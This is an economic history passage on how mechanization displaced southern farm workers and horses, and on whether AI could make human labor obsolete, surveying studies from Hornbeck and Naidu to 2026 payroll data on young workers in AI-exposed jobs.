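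*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2013) compares flooded with unflooded counties in the same states, using a sample of 163 from the cotton region. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen about 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it had not recovered by 1970. Planters in the flooded counties then bought more equipment than those in unflooded counties. The difference was clear by 1940, though it was only about four tractors per hundred farms, and it grew as machines improved. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had no such flood, show no comparable change.

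The flood did more than remove workers, which makes it harder to attribute the later differences to their loss. But planters first replaced the mules they had lost, so the new equipment did not simply replace what the flood had destroyed. Land values did not jump, which suggests that landowners saw no windfall in being forced to modernize. They had fought to keep their workers because the old system suited them.

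The war drew away many more people. According to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*, a museum page, the South's rural Black population fell by 21 percent between 1940 and 1950. Machines could not have caused much of the decline, since they picked almost no cotton in 1946.

International Harvester began selling its mechanical cotton picker in 1948. The design that worked was a picker mounted on the back of a Farmall tractor, which drove down the rows in reverse. Grove and Heinicke's estimates of the cost of harvesting a pound of cotton, in cents at 1960 prices, show why the machine spread from west to east.

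| Region | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Western growers bought mechanical cotton pickers at once. Growers in the Southeast still picked nearly everything by hand through the 1950s and then changed over quickly. In the Delta, the machine was cheaper than hand picking from the start, yet mechanization took the whole period. Cotton also needed thinning and weeding, which were best done by hand until chemicals improved in the late 1950s, so a planter with a picking machine still needed many of his workers in the spring. Some planters chose not to send workers away and let their work force shrink as people left.

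Nobody recorded the hours that pickers worked, so Grove and Heinicke measure the loss of work by the amount of cotton picked by hand. In their twelve states it fell by about 9 percent a year between 1949 and 1964, or roughly three quarters in total. Retirement alone could not account for a loss that large. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 37 percent of workers retire in 15 years. Assuming that jobs fell in line with hand-picked cotton, about half of the lost jobs would have been held by people in mid-career, even if no young person had taken up picking. Employment in farming as a whole fell at much closer to the pace of retirement, by about a quarter between 1950 and 1959.

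### Were the pickers pushed or pulled?

Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to workers leaving for higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. Grove and Heinicke conclude instead that growers' demand for pickers fell faster than the supply did, and that machines and federal limits on cotton acreage were the main causes. The real rate for picking a given weight of cotton fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, twice as much as the price of cotton. If workers had mainly left for better jobs, pickers would have become scarce and their pay should have risen.

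Grove and Heinicke's study is better than Peterson and Kislev's because it includes acreage limits and cotton prices, which Peterson and Kislev left out of their comparison of wages and machines, and has better figures for what growers paid. But the argument from falling pay is a little weaker than it looks. Growers paid pickers by weight, and yields rose by 81 percent, so a picker could probably gather more in a day, and daily earnings may have fallen less than the rate. Grove and Heinicke also accept that factory wages drew some workers away.

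The historian Gavin Wright describes the 1940s as a decade when workers were pulled off farms and the 1950s as a decade when they were pushed. That sequence fits the evidence better than any single percentage split between push and pull for the whole period. Heinicke's earlier work attributes at most a quarter of Black migration from the South, even in the 1950s, to the mechanical cotton picker alone.

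Accounts from the time differ according to who gave them. Planters in the Delta told researchers in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. Mae Bertha Carter, who lived on a cotton farm when the mechanical pickers arrived, remembered it as "the time we was told to leave the farm." A tenant in Humphreys County, Mississippi, recalled that people at first still picked the ends of the rows, which the machines missed, but that most later had no picking work at all.

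Many displaced workers may not have gone far. Grove and Heinicke suggest that some stayed put or moved to small towns, which would help explain why pockets of poverty persisted in the South. Migrants tended to have more schooling than those who stayed, so the people who had lost the most were often the least able to leave.

### What the migrants gained

People who reached northern cities usually did better than those who stayed. According to Boustan's book *Competition in the Promised Land*, nearly four million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970 and more than doubled their earnings by moving. Comparisons of migrants with brothers who stayed give similar results, so the gain does not simply reflect the ambition of those who left.

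The migration held down the wages of Black workers already in the North. *Competition in the Promised Land* reports that it added only 4.5 percent to the northern labor force but more than doubled the number of Black workers there. The newcomers competed mostly with other Black workers, because employers did not treat Black and white workers as interchangeable. If they had, the migration would have made little difference to anyone's pay. Boustan (2009), an article with the same title, estimates that without the migration, Black wages in the North would have been about 7 percent higher in 1970 and white wages would have been the same.

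A similar problem could arise without discrimination. In a model of career choice by Vindas Quesada and coauthors, an unexpected acceleration in the move into services lowers wages there for decades, and older people who already work in services lose most. This is a prediction of the model and doesn't describe a particular historical episode. Together with Boustan's estimate, it shows why counting whether displaced workers found jobs leaves out some of the people affected.

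### Farm crises and federal policy

Falling prices and debt caused the farm crisis of the 1920s. Farmers had borrowed to buy land when the First World War raised the price of crops. Farm prices then fell by about 40 percent between 1920 and 1921, while the debts stayed the same. Prices fell again, by more than half, between 1929 and 1932, and in 1933 lenders foreclosed on nearly 4 percent of American farms. Few farms had a tractor when the slump began in 1920, but tractors gradually added to the surplus of crops by freeing land that had grown feed for horses and mules.

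As part of the New Deal, the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 tried to raise farm prices by paying landowners to plant less. A landlord who planted less cotton needed fewer tenants, and if he replaced sharecroppers with hired workers, he did not have to share the payment. Many landlords evicted tenants. Heinicke and Grove, in a later article on the cotton picker, cite Wright's view that federal farm programs displaced these tenants. The payments also helped landlords buy tractors, so it is hard to separate the program's effects from those of the tractor. Black tenants had especially little chance of changing the rules, since most southern states had in effect taken away their vote by 1900.

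After the war, the government again helped growers but not the workers who lost their jobs. Its Soil Bank program paid growers to put cotton land under grass, and in 1958 it took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 percent of the area planted two years earlier. Growers received roughly what a crop would have earned them, while pickers lost the harvest work. In 1946, Congress had also doubled funding for agricultural research, which helped develop the machines and chemicals that replaced field labor. Proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move failed.

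Farm policy supported crops, land and research, and it benefited people mainly through what they owned. The Social Security Act of 1935 and the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a national minimum wage, also excluded farm laborers at first.

In 1967 a presidential commission described the result in *The People Left Behind*. It counted some 14 million poor people in rural America, many of whom no longer farmed or never had. The commission said that farm programs dated from a time when helping farmers had seemed the same as helping everyone in the countryside. It also traced part of the unrest in American cities to poor people who had moved there from the country.

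The farm crisis of the 1980s came after most of the exodus, and it mainly hurt farmers who had borrowed against their land. Exports and land prices had boomed in the 1970s. Then interest rates rose sharply, exports fell, and Iowa farmland lost more than 60 percent of its value between 1981 and 1986. Machinery added to some farmers' debts, but it did not suddenly make farmers unnecessary. This time the government helped farmers directly, with large payments and, in 1986, a new form of bankruptcy that let family farmers keep farming while they repaid what they could. But the help was unequal. In 1999 the USDA settled *Pigford v. Glickman*, a class action by Black farmers who said the department had discriminated against them in loans and other aid between 1981 and 1996.

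## The case that AI breaks the comparison

People who left farming could do other work, even if it often paid badly, whereas farm horses had almost no other work they could do once tractors and trucks replaced them. Some economists and AI developers think workers facing AI are in the horses' position.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, introduced the comparison with horses into the debate. His *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) used it to criticize the usual measure of productivity, output divided by the number of workers. Dividing a steady harvest by a falling number of horses makes each horse seem more productive every year, even as horses become less worth keeping. Farm labor figures have the same problem, so they alone are not enough to tell whether machines made farmers more valuable or took over their work.

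In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses had on farms. US unemployment had passed 10 percent the year before, but it later fell, and most economists have since treated the comparison as a failed forecast. But Leontief never thought the outcome was fixed. In his 1979 article, he pointed out that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote, and he proposed a shorter working week with support for family incomes.

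Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, revived the comparison with horses in a December 2025 essay. Jones was mainly interested in timing. Engines improved steadily for a long time while horses stayed in use, and then, by Jones's figures, the number of horses in America fell by 90 percent between 1930 and 1950.

The counts show a slower decline. In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht puts the number of US horses at 27.3 million in 1920, with about 3 million horses and mules left on farms by 1960. In 1950 the number was about 70 percent below its peak, but some of that drop came in the 1920s, so the fall between 1930 and 1950 must have been smaller. A fall of about 90 percent fits the forty years from 1920 to 1960.

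The correction weakens Jones's point about suddenness, but the loss was still nearly complete. Over the same forty years, the number of farm workers fell by about 45 percent, and most of those who left could find other jobs.

Horses had survived earlier machines for the same reasons that economists now give for optimism about people. A horse towing a canal barge could move about 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart, yet canals did not reduce demand for horses, because people shipped far more goods. Railways did destroy some horse work. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one in 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. This new work was a reinstatement effect, which the combustion engine eventually did not produce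 for horses.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. That is true by definition, since nobody can be relatively worse at everything. It was also true of horses. Suppose a horse and a tractor can each do one of these in a day:

| | Plowing | Hauling |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles |
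| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles |

The tractor is ten times as good as the horse at hauling but only five times as good at plowing, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer has three acres to plow each day and can sell any hauling there is time for. Working alone, the tractor plows for three fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse plows one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 30 ton-miles. The horse has added 10 ton-miles, worth a dollar at 10 cents each.

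The farmer will keep the horse if its upkeep costs 80 cents a day and get rid of it if upkeep costs $1.20. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but that job may still earn less than the horse's upkeep costs. The horse's value also depends on the price of hauling. If better trucks cut that price to 5 cents, a day of the horse's work is worth only 50 cents, even though the horse plows as well as before.

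Upkeep can get cheaper too. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Cheaper feed slowed the horse's decline but didn't stop it, probably because a horse also needs a stable, veterinary care and a good deal of the farmer's time. AI could likewise make many goods cheaper for people, but a worker whose pay falls faster than the cost of housing and food is still worse off.

### A machine that also does the new tasks

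The tractor was a narrow substitute for people. It replaced muscle, mostly on farms, and a farmer's daughter could still work as a typist. The engine was a general substitute for horses, meaning that it could replace them in nearly every task, including new ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described AI as "a general labor substitute" for people. If that is right, the reinstatement effect fails, because AI would do both the new tasks and the old ones.

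Two papers model this case. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages can rise indefinitely if there are always more complex tasks that machines cannot yet do. If machines can eventually do them all, wages collapse. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task framework with Acemoglu, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. The horse in the example is in much the same position, since it can earn no more than the value of the tractor time it saves.

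In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute replaces the original at the same rate in every task, so an AI that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even skilled and unskilled people are not perfect substitutes for each other. When two kinds of labor are imperfect substitutes, more of one raises the physical output of the other, because each can specialize.

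This point is sound for AI, but it explains the horse's decline poorly. Early tractors struggled with row crops, so they were far from perfect substitutes for horses, yet this only delayed the decline. The tractor in the example above is also an imperfect substitute, and the horse may still lose its place. Tabarrok accepts part of this, noting that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. Being different from the machine therefore isn't enough to secure a good wage.

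Tabarrok's second distinction is that people can use new technology and horses cannot. Better equipment, such as the canal barge and the horse-drawn binder, made horses more productive, but no horse could learn to drive a tractor. Farmers could, which is why some still earn a good living even though food is cheap. The argument applies to AI as long as AI needs people to direct it. If a fully automated business earns more from an extra dollar of equipment than a business with workers does, investors will put less money into equipment for people to use.

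For now, AI usually takes over tasks rather than whole jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The United States now has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging and a shortage of radiologists, who still check scans against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) makes a similar case for other occupations in which customers want a person or an institution needs someone to hold accountable. The example of radiologists is good evidence against predicting job losses from a demonstration of one task, but weaker evidence against the claim about general substitutes, since many farms also kept their horses after buying a tractor.

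### Whether AI reverses who gains

AI may also favor different workers than earlier machines did. Farm mechanization replaced physical work, and the high school graduates of the farm states had better jobs to go to. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, find that this was part of a general pattern. They used a language model to describe the tasks in each US occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely the text of new patents matched those descriptions. An occupation counts as exposed when many of its tasks resemble new inventions.

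Across the twentieth century, technology shifted employment toward occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Until about 1980, most innovation was related to manual tasks. Inventions related to mental work were at first associated with rising employment in the affected occupations, but after the 1960s with falling employment.

Employment in an occupation depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks, as well as on the average exposure. Employment holds up better when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can spend more time on the others. A program that files expense claims gives a professor more time for research, whereas automatic switching replaced nearly everything a telephone operator did.

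When Liu and colleagues add AI to their model, the old pattern partly reverses, and demand shifts toward occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often male. This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that AI will automate mental tasks that require little experience. It concerns relative demand, so it could be right whether total work rises or falls. If it is right, more schooling may help the children of today's office workers less than it helped the children of Iowa farmers.

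### Capital, votes and human company

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept more of Leontief's argument than most economists do. They reject the idea, close to Autor's "never-get-enough principle," that endless human wants guarantee jobs. They point out that demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900 without raising demand for horses.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that people, unlike horses, can own capital and live on what machines earn. People can also vote to share that income, and they can revolt if their government ignores them. Alaska already uses its oil revenue to pay most residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014, and its voters approved the fund behind it by two to one. But the poorer half of the population has generally owned about 5 percent of wealth or less, so most people would need to use their votes before they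 could rely on capital. These replies describe how people could live well without valuable labor, and Leontief could have agreed with all of them.

Their other reply, which does concern work, is that people want some things from other people, such as a coach's encouragement or a familiar face behind the bar. Liu and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that occupations built on dealing with people have had little exposure to new technology since the nineteenth century. But few of the technologies in that period could hold a conversation, so the record may not be a good guide to AI.

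Like Autor, Albrecht expects people to buy other things with the money they save. He argues that demand for labor will collapse only if nothing they buy involves human work anywhere in its supply chain. In 1929 most American consumer spending went to goods. Today about two thirds goes to services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. Albrecht cites research attributing over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He also cites experiments in which exclusive ownership raised the value of a work of art by 44 percent if a person had made it and by 21 percent if AI had.

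Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that human labor accounts for at least 30 percent of the value of the rest, such as elder care, live performance and therapy. Labor's share of income, S, would be at least

S ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 percent. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as firm as the two numbers that go into it. If human services kept 5 percent of spending instead of 15, the floor would be 1.5 percent.

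Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that human services might not keep 15 percent of spending. As Albrecht summarizes it, AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human services, and people who spend an evening at a concert can't spend it on something AI has made. Scarce things such as beachfront land compete for the same money, and investment may take a growing part of all spending. Trammell compares human services to original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from half to less than a fifth over decades as new drinks appeared. Albrecht replies that AI would have to draw spending away from every human service at once. That is true if their share is to fall to zero, but a slow decline in each service would be enough to bring it close to zero.

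A positive share of the economy doesn't guarantee good wages either. Even horses still have a positive share, through racing and pony rides. Albrecht is right that total pay can rise while labor's share falls, but only if the economy grows faster than the share shrinks. If labor's share falls from 60 percent to 4.5, the economy must grow more than thirteenfold to keep total pay the same. That takes about 27 years at 10 percent annual growth and more than a century at 2.5 percent.

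Tabarrok also expects the owners of AI to spend much of their new income on human work, but names two developments that could prove this wrong. People might come to spend their lives in virtual worlds where AI makes everything they want. Or robotics might advance quickly while AI's intelligence stalls, giving employers costly machines that replace many workers but add little to growth. The second case is a version of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies."

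### Employment in exposed occupations

The best current figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through the payroll company ADP. The paper finds no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

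Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Farm employment also shrank largely because fewer young people entered farming, though over a much longer time.

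Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that this measures AI's effect. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks after controlling for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They find that the gap remains after they control for remote work. Other researchers disagree. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which reviews this year's conflicting studies, cites one in which AI's apparent effect is much weaker once remote work is included.

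Studies of new graduates also seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau paper, finds that among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both can be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates of every major, and a graduate who takes a worse job is not unemployed.

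There is less evidence on whether AI is reversing who gains. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, the Pew Research Center's Nicole Smith (2026) reports that the gap in job growth came largely from workers without a bachelor's degree. That is roughly the direction Liu and colleagues predict, but they predict which occupations grow, while Pew compares men and women within the exposed ones.

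These figures count against the view that AI has already caused mass unemployment, as does the 4 percent unemployment rate in November 2026. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, but CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. The figures also give some support to the narrower claim that AI is closing off entry-level work. They cannot yet test Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years, because the five years have not passed.

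Albrecht and Trammell disagree about an economy in which AI does most of the work, so today's payrolls cannot settle their dispute. Stable total employment cannot rule out a general substitute for human labor either, since the number of American horses grew for eighty years before it fell. A change among experienced workers would be more informative. Liu and colleagues find that earlier technologies reduced employment among people already in exposed occupations as well as among new entrants. If experienced workers begin to show the gap that young workers show now, the gap will be harder to explain as a problem of starting a career.
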